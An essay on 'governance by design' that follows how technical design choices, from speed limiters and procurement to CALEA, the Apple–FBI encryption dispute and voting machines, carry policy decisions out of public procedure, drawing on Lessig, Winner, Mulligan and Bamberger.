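# Governance by design: how policy choices are made in technical details and escape public debate

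## How technical design can regulate behaviour

Governance by design is the purposeful use of technology to embed values or policies. A speed limit and a speed limiter show how it differs from ordinary law. If a road sign sets a limit of 55 miles per hour, a driver can still do 70. She may get away with it, or a police officer may stop her and either ticket her or wave her on because her passenger needs a hospital. She can contest a ticket before a judge. If her car instead has a limiter that cuts the engine's power at 55, she cannot go faster by pressing the pedal.

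A speed limit of 55 and a limiter set to 55 impose the same maximum, but the limiter takes away the driver's choice to disobey. Law threatens punishment after the act, while a physical obstacle works at the moment of the act. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) remarks in *The Law of the Horse* that nobody walks through a brick wall and takes the punishment later. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) discusses a more radical conclusion drawn by the British legal theorist Roger Brownsword. He argues that a golf cart kept on a set path by satellite positioning gives the golfer no instruction, but replaces the question of what she ought to do with the question of what she can do. Mireille Hildebrandt, another theorist in the debate, prefers to call this a new, technological kind of norm. Whichever label is right, a driver who keeps to 55 because of a limiter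 has not obeyed anybody. Drivers also cannot show that they find a limit absurd by breaking it in large numbers, which is one way legislators learn that a rule is bad.

Police officers have discretion to decide cases where the rules do not dictate the answer, and judges can hear excuses, but software can do neither. In *Regulation by Software*, James Grimmelmann (2005) compares loose standards, such as "drive safely", with hard rules, such as a speed limit of 55. He places software at the extreme hard-rule end of that scale because a computer, once programmed, decides mechanically. A designer can add an exception for emergencies, but must anticipate it and define it precisely enough for a machine to detect. An essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound makes the same point about speed bumps, which enforce a 25-mile-an-hour limit but can lead to deaths if they delay ambulances. However, an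 officer who can listen to a good excuse can also take a bribe or pick on drivers of one race, and Grimmelmann counts it among software's features that its rules leave no room for such subversion.

Regulating through software also shifts the burden of acting from the state to the people affected. The state has to catch a speeding driver and bring a case, and until it does, the driver has what she wanted. Grimmelmann observes that with software, the people affected can at best try to undo what the program has already done.

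The driver may also not know that there is a rule. Anyone who can read a sign can learn the limit, but a driver whose car stops accelerating may conclude either that somebody has restricted it or that its engine is weak. Grimmelmann notes that in more complicated systems, people often have no reasonable way to find out what is permitted and what is forbidden, and even experts may not understand why a program acts as it does.

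Most technology is less absolute than the limiter. Some designs only make an act harder, or make one option the default. Brownsword distinguishes technology that removes options from technology that helps officials apply rules, and from machines that apply the rules in the officials' place. When a computer refuses someone a licence, it applies a rule that somebody wrote into software. Discretion and notice can disappear there just as they do with the limiter, even though nothing has stopped the applicant from acting. Ződi and Bódig warn against exaggerating how new any of this is.

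### Winner, Reidenberg and Lessig

The best-known early statement of the idea is the political theorist Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, published in *Daedalus* in 1980. Winner argued that artifacts can have politics in two ways. One is that the design or arrangement of a particular thing can settle a dispute in a community, where a different design would have settled it differently. His most famous example was a set of low bridges that the planner Robert Moses built on Long Island. According to the account Winner followed, the bridges kept buses off the parkways, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on buses from reaching the beach. Later scholars have disputed that story, but his argument does not depend on it. Winner also mentioned buildings that shut out people with disabilities, mostly because the designers had not thought about them.

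A technology can also require a certain distribution of power, or at least be most compatible with one, however it is designed. Winner's clearest case was the atomic bomb, because anyone who owns one needs a closed and strictly disciplined chain of command. A speed limiter is political only in the way the bridges and the stairs are, since its makers could set it at 55 or 75, or leave it out. Having these options makes their design choice look like a policy choice. Winner's category is wider than governance by design, though, because it includes the architect who forgets about wheelchairs and has no policy in mind.

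In *Lex Informatica*, Joel Reidenberg (1998) brought this idea into law. He argued that legislation is not the only source of information policy on a network, meaning the rules on who may collect, see, copy or pass on information. The capabilities of the technology and the choices of system designers also impose rules on everyone who takes part. People make these rules when they design the network, set technical standards and configure systems, and even a user's preferences create a local default. If a browser accepts tracking files until its user changes a setting, that setting is in effect a privacy rule for everyone who never changes it. The Latin title echoes *lex mercatoria*, the customary law that medieval merchants developed among themselves. Reidenberg advised policymakers to understand, consciously recognise and encourage this body of rules.

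Lessig offered a general scheme. In *The Law of the Horse* he describes four kinds of constraint on what a person does:

- Law, which threatens punishment by the state.
- Social norms, which a community enforces through disapproval or exclusion.
- Markets, which constrain through price.
- Architecture, by which he means the physical world as people find it, including the parts that other people made.

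Law, social norms, markets and architecture together regulate behaviour. Architecture does so through physical constraints. A wall stops a person from snooping on the neighbours, and a highway between two districts limits how much their residents mix. On the internet, the equivalent is code, the software and hardware that determine whether a visitor must give a password, whether a site can trace her, and whether she can encrypt what she writes.

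The scheme is useful mainly because it shows how a government can use one constraint to influence another. Lessig's *Code v2* (2006; first edition 1999) takes seatbelts as an example. A legislature that wants more people to wear them can require it by law, fund a campaign that makes not wearing one shameful, subsidise insurers who give belt-wearers a discount, or order carmakers to fit an ignition that will not start until the belt is fastened. Only the legal requirement to wear a belt addresses the driver directly. The other measures are also laws, but they affect the driver through social disapproval, insurance prices and the design of the car. Lessig expected that regulating code would be the most effective form of regulation on the internet, where code is much easier to change than roads or buildings.

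Other scholars have found the scheme too simple. Julie Cohen (2021), in *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*, calls it a flat taxonomy that treats the four forces as different in kind and origin, and as competing with each other. She thinks Reidenberg better understood how they interact, and she notes that he focused directly on how to bring public authority into the processes that produce technical standards. Grimmelmann objects that Lessig treated software as a kind of building. Software is automatic and immediate, like a wall, but it is also plastic, because programmers can implement almost any system they can describe exactly. A speed bump slows every car in the same way, while a speed limiter could set one limit for new drivers and another for everyone else, change both after dark, and receive new limits overnight. In this respect, software is more like legislation than a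 road. It is also more fragile than either, since a small error or an intruder can make the whole system fail at once.

### How regulation through architecture can hide its source

Lessig worried chiefly about accountability. When a state openly orders people to do something, they know who is giving the order, and they can vote for representatives who will repeal it. If officials can get the same result through architecture, people may never realise that someone decided to constrain them. Lessig gives the small example of a chat room on AOL, an early internet provider, that admitted only 23 people. Someone had picked that number, which could as well have been 230, and nobody had given a reason for it. A visitor would probably suppose that the technology required the limit.

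The technique does not depend on computers. In the late 1980s the Reagan administration barred doctors in federally funded family-planning clinics from discussing abortion as a method of family planning, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). Patients would have recognised a government poster against abortion as politics, but a patient whose doctor declined to discuss the subject was likely to take this for a medical opinion. Lessig sums up the problem in *Code v2*: "Indirection misdirects responsibility." He accepted that people can sometimes tell that architecture is deliberate, since nobody believes that a speed bump got there by accident. But he thought the danger was greater online because people there so readily take a programmer's decision for a fact of nature.

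His second concern was what he called over-inclusiveness. Two designs may solve the same problem, but one may also make much more regulation possible. To keep children away from pornography, for instance, a browser could signal only that its user is a minor. Alternatively, adults could carry digital certificates of age, citizenship and residence, which a government could then use to control access to many other things. Speed limiters involve the same choice. A limiter with a single fixed maximum needs no information about the driver, but one that adjusts to the local limit has to identify the road the car is on, and a record of that is useful for much more than road safety.

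Not everyone accepted that private code should count as regulation. The president of an internet business wrote to a magazine that he would take the programmers over the government's lawyers any time, so long as the programmers did not carry guns and badges. He had a point, since companies cannot use force as a government can and their customers can go elsewhere. Lessig replied that the president had conceded the main point, that companies also try to control how their customers behave.

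### The public procedures that design can bypass

Lessig linked his worry to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an American statute that requires some openness from government bodies. Design can bypass the process by which the United States makes public rules.

The US Congress passes statutes with general aims and delegates the power to write most of the detailed rules to government agencies. For example, Congress might tell a transport agency to reduce road deaths and let the agency decide what equipment trucks must carry. The agency has engineers and time, which legislators lack. But its staff are unelected, and its valid rules bind people just as statutes do.

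So for most binding rules, the Act requires the agency to follow a procedure called notice and comment. Suppose the agency wants every new truck to have a limiter set at 55. It must publish the proposal and the legal authority for it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Anyone may then comment. Truckers might say that overtaking will become dangerous, manufacturers might dispute the cost, and fire departments might ask for an exemption. The agency must consider these comments and publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose with the final rule. Courts expect that statement to answer the significant objections. This process leaves a public record of how the agency arrived at 55 and why. The procedure has exceptions, including rules of internal procedure, statements of how the agency interprets existing law, and emergencies.

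Those reasons matter because someone harmed by the rule can challenge it in court. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, judges strike down agency action that lacks a reasoned basis. They check whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and explained how that evidence supports its choice, not whether 55 is the best speed. They hold the agency to the explanation it gave at the time. In the leading case, from 1983, the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a requirement for automatic seatbelts or airbags in cars, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

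The same section of the Act, at 5 U.S.C. 553(a)(2), exempts contracts from notice and comment, along with agency management and personnel, public property, loans, grants and benefits. The usual justification is that in these matters the government acts as an employer, an owner or a customer, and not as a lawmaker. An agency that buys desks is not ordering the public to do anything, and taking public comment on each purchase would bring routine business to a halt. The argument is weaker for benefits and grants, which plainly affect people outside the government. In 1969 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, recommended that Congress end the exemption for everything on the list except management and personnel.

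Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger (2019) explain in *Procurement as Policy* that the rules for government purchasing serve values such as a good price, fair bidding, innovation and competition, and generally allow only a competitor that lost out to challenge the result. A separate federal statute requires public comment on many of the general regulations about how agencies buy. Neither the purchasing rules nor this statute gives the public a say in what a particular product does once it is in use.

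Purchases are exempt from notice and comment on the assumption that they concern only the buyer, but technology can make that assumption false. Suppose an agency buys vans to lend to charities, and the manufacturer has set their speed limiters at 55 mph. The contract covers only price, delivery and repairs. The charities' drivers are then held to a speed limit that no official proposed and no one justified, though whether that is undemocratic is a separate question. Arbitrary-and-capricious review can still apply without notice and comment, but a court needs a decision to review and a record of the agency's reasons, and the agency may not know that there was anything to decide. If the manufacturer sells the same vans to private buyers, the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the setting at all, because it binds only federal agencies.

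## Mulligan and Bamberger's argument

The charities' vans are an invented example, but in *Saving Governance-By-Design*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2018) argue that such gaps in public control have become a general problem. Both teach at the University of California, Berkeley, Mulligan at the School of Information and Bamberger at the law school. The definition of governance by design as a purposeful use of technology comes from them. Their 2018 version mentions only values, and they later added policies.

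Mulligan and Bamberger start by observing that governments and companies regulate behaviour through the design of everything from the backbone of the internet to consumer gadgets, to promote privacy, security, intellectual property, innovation or free expression. Legal scholars had written about individual fights, such as those over police access to encrypted data and over digital rights management, the software locks that stop people copying films and music. Mulligan and Bamberger think these scholars missed what the fights have in common. They argue that governing through technology is becoming "a central mode of policymaking", and that legislatures, agencies, courts and international bodies lack the means to keep it under public control. These institutions discuss the values in a design haphazardly, if at all, and rarely ask whether technology should be enforcing a value in the first place.

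It is hard to say how central the practice has become. The article's four case studies of recent battles over technology can show how this kind of policymaking goes wrong, but not how common it is. Legislation is better evidence of that. Bamberger and Mulligan (2018), in *Public Law Norms for "Governance-by-Design"*, trace the American practice to the mid-1990s, when Congress required telecommunications networks to give law enforcement access to certain user information. They write that policymakers have increasingly turned to design since then. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, obliges organisations to build data protection into their systems, and its AI Act also regulates design. This evidence is enough to call the practice common and growing, but calling it central would require comparing it with taxes, subsidies, licences and criminal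 penalties.

Mulligan and Bamberger call the battles "design wars", a phrase they had used in the title of a March 2016 article on the dispute between Apple and the FBI. In a design war, the two sides fight over what a technology will make possible, and the winner's values go into the product. *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) repeats their objection that choices between values should be made through democratic deliberation, not such a contest. Still, people can at least see from a design war that there is something to argue about. Mulligan and Bamberger think the effects are more insidious when a technology regulates people and nobody has discussed it.

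### The four failings

Mulligan and Bamberger argue that technological fixes are too broad. A legislator who turns to technology tends to get one rule for every case that cannot balance competing claims or adapt when circumstances change. Because designs are durable, this should worry even the people whose values prevail. Mulligan and Bamberger want to privilege human rights, but they are wary of "baking" even those into a system at a single point in time. They prefer designs that enable a value, with defaults that people can change to reach a different result.

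Governance by design also tends to favour one or a few values at the expense of others. Whoever starts the process usually has a particular aim and pursues it in a forum devoted to that aim. For example, a copyright committee considering locks for films would hear from studios and perhaps libraries, but it might not think to invite security researchers, even though the locks may stop them from examining the software. Mulligan and Bamberger think that broad human rights are especially likely to be overlooked in this way.

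A third complaint is that agencies, legislatures and courts often lack technical expertise and almost never involve designers, engineers or researchers who study technology's social effects. Hiring engineers would solve only part of the problem, because an agency with power over one subject may have no authority to weigh a design's effects on another. Bamberger and Mulligan therefore recommend that several congressional committees review and shape a bill of this kind, so that one committee's narrow agenda does not determine the outcome.

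Finally, private bodies such as companies often make decisions that affect the whole public, or the process makes a technical choice look inevitable and apolitical. *Saving Governance-By-Design* says such choices "recede from the political". Lessig has a similar worry about architecture that hides its source.

These failings overlap. A regulator with a narrow mandate will tend to favour one value, and a private process will leave out people who could have warned that a fix was too broad. Most of them also occur without any technology. Legislatures pass clumsy statutes, agencies focus too narrowly, and lobbyists draft bills in private. Technology adds rigid enforcement and makes policy harder to recognise as such. Concealment is therefore the most distinctive part of Mulligan and Bamberger's diagnosis. They propose four rules, ranging from modesty in design to keeping policymaking public,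 and much of this remedy is meant to counter concealment.

### Policies that nobody intended

Under the 2018 definition, somebody must be trying to embed a value. The definition covers a government that orders phone companies to make their networks tappable, and a company that quietly pursues an aim through its products. It less clearly covers governments buying policies without knowing it, the practice that Mulligan and Bamberger criticize in *Procurement as Policy* (2019).

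That article opens with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after consulting COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Loomis objected, among other things, to how the program accounted for gender. In 2017 the US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, conceded that using gender in such assessments raises a serious constitutional question, but advised the Court not to hear the case because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no record that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about the matter. All the evidence they found suggested that the state had left the decision to the vendor.

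Wisconsin adopted COMPAS so that judges would take a defendant's risk into account. It apparently had no purpose concerning gender, and the policy on gender came with the software. The definition covers both articles if it requires a purpose only in the decision to govern with a tool, and not in every choice inside the tool. Mulligan and Bamberger's wording supports this reading. In their 2018 article they wrote that important values are sacrificed "sometimes inadvertently", and they later described that article as covering both unwitting and intentional choices between values.

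Even this reading excludes some cases. Winner's architect who forgot about wheelchairs was not trying to govern anybody, and neither was the agency that bought vans with a limiter already set. A single theory can cover these cases too, but only if it is about missing public procedure, regardless of intention. The 2019 article comes close to that position.

The remedy still depends on whether the official knows that she is making policy. If she does, a court can order her to publish and explain it. If not, somebody must first find the choice and show what depends on it. Mulligan and Bamberger use "political visibility" to mean the public's ability to see that a technical decision settles a political question, and what that question is. Disclosure alone may not provide this visibility. If Wisconsin had published the complete code of COMPAS, most readers would still not have found the policy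 on gender.

### What the term covers

Many scholars of technology hold that every technology carries values, because any design makes some things easier to do than others. Mulligan and Bamberger draw on this work, but their complaint is about institutions. Technologies would still carry values in a society with excellent public procedures. The narrower focus on institutions is also more practical, because no agency could hold a hearing on every design decision. An agency could use purpose to choose which designs to examine, although the Loomis case shows that this would miss some important ones.

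Privacy by design means building privacy protection into a product from the start instead of adding it later. It is a form of governance by design in which somebody has already chosen privacy as the value to build in, so it can go wrong in all the ways Mulligan and Bamberger describe. The phrase is also vague. Ford (2026), in *By Design*, finds that people use this and similar phrases in very different ways, with little agreement on why design matters.

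Ford thinks that part of the trouble lies in two meanings of "design", which can refer to an object's form, as its user sees it, or its function. In the physical world the two go together. A padlock is hard and chunky because it needs to be strong to keep things secure, and people have learned to infer what a thing does from how it looks. Software breaks that connection, since a program can show its user one thing while doing another. A phone with a secret means of access can look exactly like a phone without one, which helps to explain why political visibility is so difficult to achieve with software.

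Writing law as machine-readable rules differs from governance by design. A government could publish its speed limits as a data file, and a navigation app might display them, but the file would not stop anyone from speeding. If carmakers then fitted limiters that enforced the limits in the file, that would be governance by design.

Scholars also disagree about who can regulate by design. Prifti (2024), in *The theory of 'Regulation By Design'*, describes two camps. Essentialists define regulation as rules that state institutions enact and enforce, so for them regulation by design mainly means public rules for design, such as a statute that makes carmakers fit limiters. Functionalists count anything that steers behaviour as regulation, whoever is responsible for it. They treat design as one tool alongside law, social norms and markets, so for them the term means ruling through design. Only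 functionalists would say that a carmaker that fits limiters on its own initiative is regulating.

Prifti rejects both positions. Essentialists overlook the power of companies and other private actors. Functionalists treat design as a neutral instrument, and they have trouble separating legitimate from illegitimate regulation because they group every kind of steering together. Prifti proposes instead that regulation is rule-making within social practices such as law and design. On this account, designers make rules as they design, whether or not a regulator has asked them to. This describes much engineering work fairly, but it leaves open when the public should have to accept a designer's rule.

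Mulligan and Bamberger are closer to the functionalists. Their definition does not specify who must do the embedding, and they write about hidden "government and corporate aims" together. Unlike the functionalists in Prifti's account, they do not treat technology as neutral, and they judge private design by standards from public law. Applying these standards to companies can seem unfair, since companies are not elected and do not claim to be legislatures. It is easier to defend when a company's design determines whether a public law can work at all, as with encryption.

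### Police access to private communications

Encryption scrambles data so that only somebody with the right key can read it. The long dispute over whether governments should have a way around it developed alongside an older dispute about telephones. In the early 1990s, American phone companies were installing digital equipment that was harder to tap than the old lines, and the FBI warned Congress that court-approved wiretaps would stop working. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires carriers to have equipment that can isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to police who have legal authority to listen. Bamberger and Mulligan begin their history with this "surveillance by design".

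CALEA illustrates what Mulligan and Bamberger mean by an overbroad fix. A wiretap order covers particular suspects for a limited time, and American judges approved only about a thousand such orders in 1994. The Act applies to carriers' entire networks all the time, so it changes the phone system for everybody. In 2024 US officials discovered that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into several large carriers. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said the hackers had copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The hackers also took ordinary call records, which carriers keep for their own reasons, so CALEA does not account for all the damage. But a system that collects suspects' communications in one place is an obvious target for spies.

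In other respects the Act is a poor example of these failings. Congress debated it openly. The Act bars law enforcement from dictating a specific design, and it requires a carrier to decrypt a message only if the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. The industry then wrote a technical standard. The FBI thought it too weak, privacy advocates thought it went too far, and both complained to the Federal Communications Commission, the agency in charge. The Commission sought public comment and added several of the capabilities the FBI wanted. In 2000 a federal appeals court struck down four of these additions because the Commission had not properly explained why the Act required them or adequately addressed cost and privacy. The court applied arbitrary-and-capricious review to a design choice much as it would to a speed limit. Existing institutions can therefore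 govern some designs, at least when a statute puts an agency in charge and the agency has to give its reasons in public.

Encryption mostly escaped this arrangement. The Clinton administration promoted the Clipper Chip, a device designed by the National Security Agency that would encrypt phone calls while letting the government obtain the keys. In *Policy vs. Technology*, Schneier (2020) recalls going to Washington with other cryptographers in 1993 or 1994 to argue for strong encryption. They met Ed Markey, then a member of the House of Representatives and one of their strongest supporters. Markey opposed forcing phone makers to use the chip, but he still wanted the cryptographers to compromise with the FBI. This startled them, because they had thought that having the right answer was enough. Mulligan and Bamberger stress how little regulators know about technology, but Schneier's story suggests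 that engineers can be just as ignorant about politics, so involving more of them in policymaking would not by itself produce good policy.

### Apple and the FBI

In September 2014 Apple released phone software that encrypted most of a user's data with a key tied to the user's passcode. The company said it could no longer extract this data for police, even with a warrant. Apple made this decision without any public procedure, though it had large consequences for criminal investigations.

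The conflict came to a head after Syed Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone, which belonged to the county, and had a warrant to search it, but ten wrong passcode guesses might erase the data. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software for the phone that would remove the limit on guesses and the delays between them, and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In This Corner…The Apple v. FBI Cage Match* (2016), the county had not used a free Apple program that would have let administrators unlock the phone, even remotely. Using it might have prevented a national dispute about the limits of government power.

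The judge acted under the All Writs Act of 1789, which allows federal courts to issue orders that help them carry out their other powers. Crooked Timber's *That Apple FBI back door thing* (2016) points out that the FBI had no legislation requiring this kind of help and had found a judge to order it instead. A judge applying the Act considers how closely the company is connected with the case, how heavy a burden the order would impose, and whether the government needs the assistance. These factors concern only Apple, the FBI and a single phone. Apple also warned of what might happen if the software leaked or another government asked for it. Those may have been the most important questions for the public, but they did not fit easily into the legal test. The court had neither the authority nor the staff to set general encryption policy.

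Congress did have the authority. In April 2016 two senators released a draft bill that would have required companies to make encrypted data readable when a court ordered it, but it never became law. The case had already ended in March, when the FBI announced that an outside party had shown it a way into the phone and dropped its request before any higher court could rule.

Granick, in *Who Sets the Rules of the Privacy and Security Game?*, took Apple's side but rejected the common description of the case as privacy against security. In her view, the FBI's warrant both respected and overrode the gunman's privacy interests. She thought the real dispute was over who gets to write the rules in software, whether the FBI, Congress, private industry or individual users. This is close to Mulligan and Bamberger's account, and it explains why their theory does not automatically favour Apple.

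Police and security services can use much of that theory. When a judge signs a warrant, she has weighed a suspect's privacy against the public's need for evidence, under rules that voters can change through their representatives. If a company makes the evidence unreadable, its private design choice overrides a public decision. The Justice Department accused Apple of designing and marketing its products so that technology, rather than the law, controlled access to data. At a conference in March 2016, Attorney General Loretta Lynch stressed that Apple had already helped the authorities get into several iPhones, as SC Media's *Ready to rumble apple vs fbi* reported. The order to Apple covered only one phone and allowed the company to keep the special software on its own premises. Refusing access also harms people, including the families of people whose killers the police cannot identify.

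Apple's supporters replied that a way in cannot be reserved for the right people, because anyone who steals or copies it can use it. The break-in at the American carriers shows that this risk is real. Granick adds that other governments, even democratic ones, may demand the same access without a judge's approval. Investigators also have other ways to get evidence, such as location records, backups that Apple can read, and flaws in individual phones like the one the FBI eventually used. Breaking into one phone is much narrower than weakening all of them, but it gives the police a reason to keep the flaw secret, which leaves other owners of the same model exposed.

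The privacy side has the better evidence on the engineering question, since nobody has shown how to give governments dependable access without creating a serious new risk for everybody else. That evidence does not settle how many unsolved crimes a society should accept in return for safer phones, and neither an Apple product launch nor a magistrate's order is a good way to decide that.

### The secret British notice

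Britain's government has the kind of statutory power that the FBI lacked. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can serve a company with a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance. A senior judge must approve the notice. Parliament debated this power in public, but the company may not reveal that it has received a notice without the home secretary's permission, so the power's application to a particular product is secret.

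In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data that users anywhere in the world had stored in iCloud. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which Apple holds no key to most of a user's stored data. Without this setting, Apple can read a user's backups and hand them over when the law requires it. The setting was close to what Bamberger and Mulligan recommend, since it let users decide which value to put first. Two weeks after the report, Apple stopped offering the setting in the United Kingdom and did not say whether it had received an order. British customers could see that the setting was gone, but no official would confirm that a government decision was the reason.

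Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the government had issued a new notice, this time limited to the data of British users.

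Some secrecy is reasonable here, because criminals could use a public list of the services that police can read to decide which ones to avoid. This is a good reason to hide a particular operation, but a weaker reason to hide whether the government may take away a form of encryption that any member of the public could previously choose. Americans could argue about the San Bernardino phone because the Justice Department had made its request in open court, while the British public learned about the Apple notice from a leak to a foreign newspaper.

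## Voting machines

Congress openly debated the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which listed what a state's voting equipment had to do. The Act did not say whether voters had to be able to see the record that officials would later use in a recount, so that major decision was left to whoever chose the machines. Many states bought touchscreens that kept votes only in electronic memory, where voters could not see the record, even though few of their legislators had discussed the issue.

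### What the Act required and left open

George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by carrying Florida by 537 votes. Many Floridians had voted on punch cards. MIT Election Lab's *Voting technology* describes how these worked: the voter used a stylus to push a small piece out of a card, and a card reader counted the holes. In Florida some of the pieces stayed attached, and county officials spent weeks arguing over whether a dent was a vote. Congress wanted to replace that equipment. From January 2006, the Act required voting systems in federal elections to do the following:

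- Let voters check and correct their choices in private before casting a ballot, and warn anyone who had picked too many candidates for an office. Places that counted paper ballots centrally could rely on voter education and instructions instead of a warning.
- Give people with disabilities, including blind people, the same privacy and independence as other voters, with at least one suitable machine in every polling place. Systems also had to serve the language minorities that the Voting Rights Act protects.
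- Produce "a permanent paper record with a manual audit capacity", which officials could use in a recount.

Many states and manufacturers read the Act's demand for a paper record loosely enough to allow machines without paper ballots. The Act did not say that the voter had to see the record, so a touchscreen machine could store votes in memory and print them after the polls closed. Such a printout is of little use for checking the software, because a machine that has stored a vote for the wrong candidate will print the wrong candidate too.

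Some of this silence was deliberate. Another section of the Act left the methods of compliance to each state's discretion, which made sense because states run U.S. elections. Congress had also heard the opposing case from the computer scientist Rebecca Mercuri, who had long argued that voters need a paper record they can check and who testified before a House committee in 2001.

The Act's money and deadlines encouraged states to buy quickly. States received $3.1 billion, according to AllGov's *Election Assistance Commission (EAC)*. The Act also created the commission, a small federal agency, to write guidelines for voting systems and certify equipment. The commission had no members until December 2003, and it adopted its first guidelines two years later, weeks before the deadline for meeting the Act's requirements. According to the commission's *Certified Voting Systems*, its full certification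 programme took effect only in January 2007. States had therefore spent much of the money before the commission could test what they were buying. Laboratories had tested machines against older federal standards, but the manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories, and the public could not read most of the reports.

A single touchscreen machine seemed to meet all the requirements of the Help America Vote Act. It could stop voters from choosing too many candidates, show them a summary to check, and read the ballot aloud to those who could not see it. The Act named this type of machine as one way to meet the accessibility requirement. By 2006, almost four in ten registered voters lived in places that used electronic machines.

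### How each kind of machine records a vote

Voting without paper is older than computers. On lever machines, which MIT Election Lab dates to the 1890s, voters chose candidates behind a curtain and then pulled a lever that added one to each chosen candidate's counter. Many machines had an interlock that kept voters from choosing too many candidates. Officials read the counters when the polls closed, but nobody could recount individual votes because the machines kept only totals.

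A paperless touchscreen, or direct-recording electronic machine, involves a similar tradeoff. The voter touches the names she wants, reviews a summary and casts her ballot, and the software saves her choices to memory. The same machine can switch to Spanish or Vietnamese, enlarge the type, or work with headphones and a keypad. It never interprets stray pencil marks, and it can report totals within minutes. But if officials suspect a software error, they have no independent record to count.

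Some states added a printer that shows each voter her choices on a roll of paper behind glass. Nevada used these printers statewide in 2004. The roll gives auditors a paper record to count, but it can also weaken the secret ballot because it stores votes in the order people cast them. Someone who noted the order in which people used the machine could work out how a neighbour voted.

With an optical scanner, voters fill in ovals on a sheet of paper and the scanner counts them. A scanner in the polling place can return a ballot with too many marks to the voter, but one in a central office reads ballots after voters have gone home. Voters mark the paper before any software handles it, so this design is the best of these designs for independent recounts. But some voters circle names or make faint marks that the scanner misreads. Voters who cannot see the paper or hold a pen need help, and the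 county must prepare ballots in every required language.

A ballot-marking device combines a touchscreen with a scanner. The voter makes her choices on the screen, with the same headphones and languages available, and the device prints her choices on paper. She can read the printout before she feeds it into a scanner, and officials keep it for recounts. The printout may look like an ordinary ballot with the ovals filled in, but on many models it is a short list of names with a barcode or QR code for the scanner.

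### The case for touchscreens

Before the Act, a blind voter usually had to tell a relative or a poll worker whom she wanted to vote for, and trust that person to mark the ballot correctly and keep the vote secret. With an audio ballot, many blind people voted in secret for the first time. Voters who could not hold a pen used switches, including some operated by breath.

Disability groups therefore had good reason to resist computer scientists' demands for paper records. Blind voters could not read a paper roll behind glass, so making the paper the official record would give sighted voters a check that blind voters lacked. In 2003 the Justice Department advised that printers producing these rolls were lawful only if blind voters had a similar way to check their votes. The following year, California's secretary of state withdrew approval for many touchscreen machines, and disability groups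 sued to have it restored. A federal judge refused, holding that disability law did not guarantee disabled voters a way of voting comparable in every respect to everyone else's.

Critics pointed out that the National Federation of the Blind had accepted $1 million from Diebold, one of the manufacturers. The payment is a reason to scrutinize the federation's technical claims, but blind people had an interest in a secret ballot regardless of it. Security experts at first had no good way to provide one, because ballot-marking devices were still uncommon. A state choosing a machine had to weigh two public values, security and a secret ballot for blind voters, and decide how much of each to give up.

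### The missing votes in Sarasota County

In November 2006 the Republican Vern Buchanan beat the Democrat Christine Jennings by 369 votes in Florida's 13th congressional district. In Sarasota County, nearly 18,000 of the roughly 120,000 ballots cast on paperless touchscreens, or about 15 percent, contained no vote in the race. The rate of these undervotes was 2.5 percent among paper ballots cast by mail. Officials held a recount, but for the touchscreen ballots they could check only what the machines had stored.

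Jennings asked a court for the machines' source code, the instructions that programmers write. The manufacturer, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), replied that it was a trade secret. Judge William Gary refused her request in December 2006. He considered her experts' theories conjecture and thought that granting access would gut the legal protection for trade secrets. A higher court left his decision in place. Jennings needed evidence of a fault to get the code, but the code was one of the best places to look for that evidence. Defendants who want to examine the software behind their risk scores face a similar obstacle.

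Experts working for the government did see the code. A team commissioned by Florida and led by Florida State University found security weaknesses but no bug that would explain the undervotes. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, then verified the software on 115 machines, tested 112 ways of voting in the race, and deliberately miscalibrated two machines. It reported in 2008 that none of these tests found a problem.

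The layout of the ballot is a better explanation. Sarasota put the congressional race at the top of a screen that also held the much longer list of candidates for governor, and many voters seem to have missed it. In *Ballot Formats, Touchscreens, and Undervotes* (2008), the political scientists Laurin Frisina, Michael Herron, James Honaker and Jeffrey Lewis compared nearby counties. Charlotte and Lee counties used the same type of machine but put the attorney general's race on the governor's screen, and that race had the high undervote there. The researchers concluded that the layout had almost certainly caused Sarasota's undervotes and that Jennings would probably have won without them.

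The summary screen showed voters that they had skipped a race and gave them a chance to correct the error, but thousands apparently missed that too. Every voter could see the design choice that mattered most, and publishing the code or adding a printer would not necessarily have led anyone to question it beforehand. Still, without an independent record of votes, Sarasota's voters had to rely on experts to rule out a software fault.

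### California's review of voting systems

California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, decided which machines counties could use, so unlike Jennings, she could demand source code from manufacturers that wanted to stay in the market. In 2007 she commissioned the University of California to examine systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Some teams read the code, while others tried to break into the machines, studied the manuals or tested access for disabled voters.

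The teams that attacked the machines got past the security of all three systems. The code reviewers found that, on some systems, a person with brief access to one machine could plant software that spread through the county's central computer to other machines at a later election. Manufacturers and many county officials complained that the testers had access to code and equipment that an ordinary attacker would not have, and that no poll workers were watching them. This is a fair criticism of any claim about how likely an attack was, but it is less convincing as a response to the risk from dishonest employees, who may already have that access.

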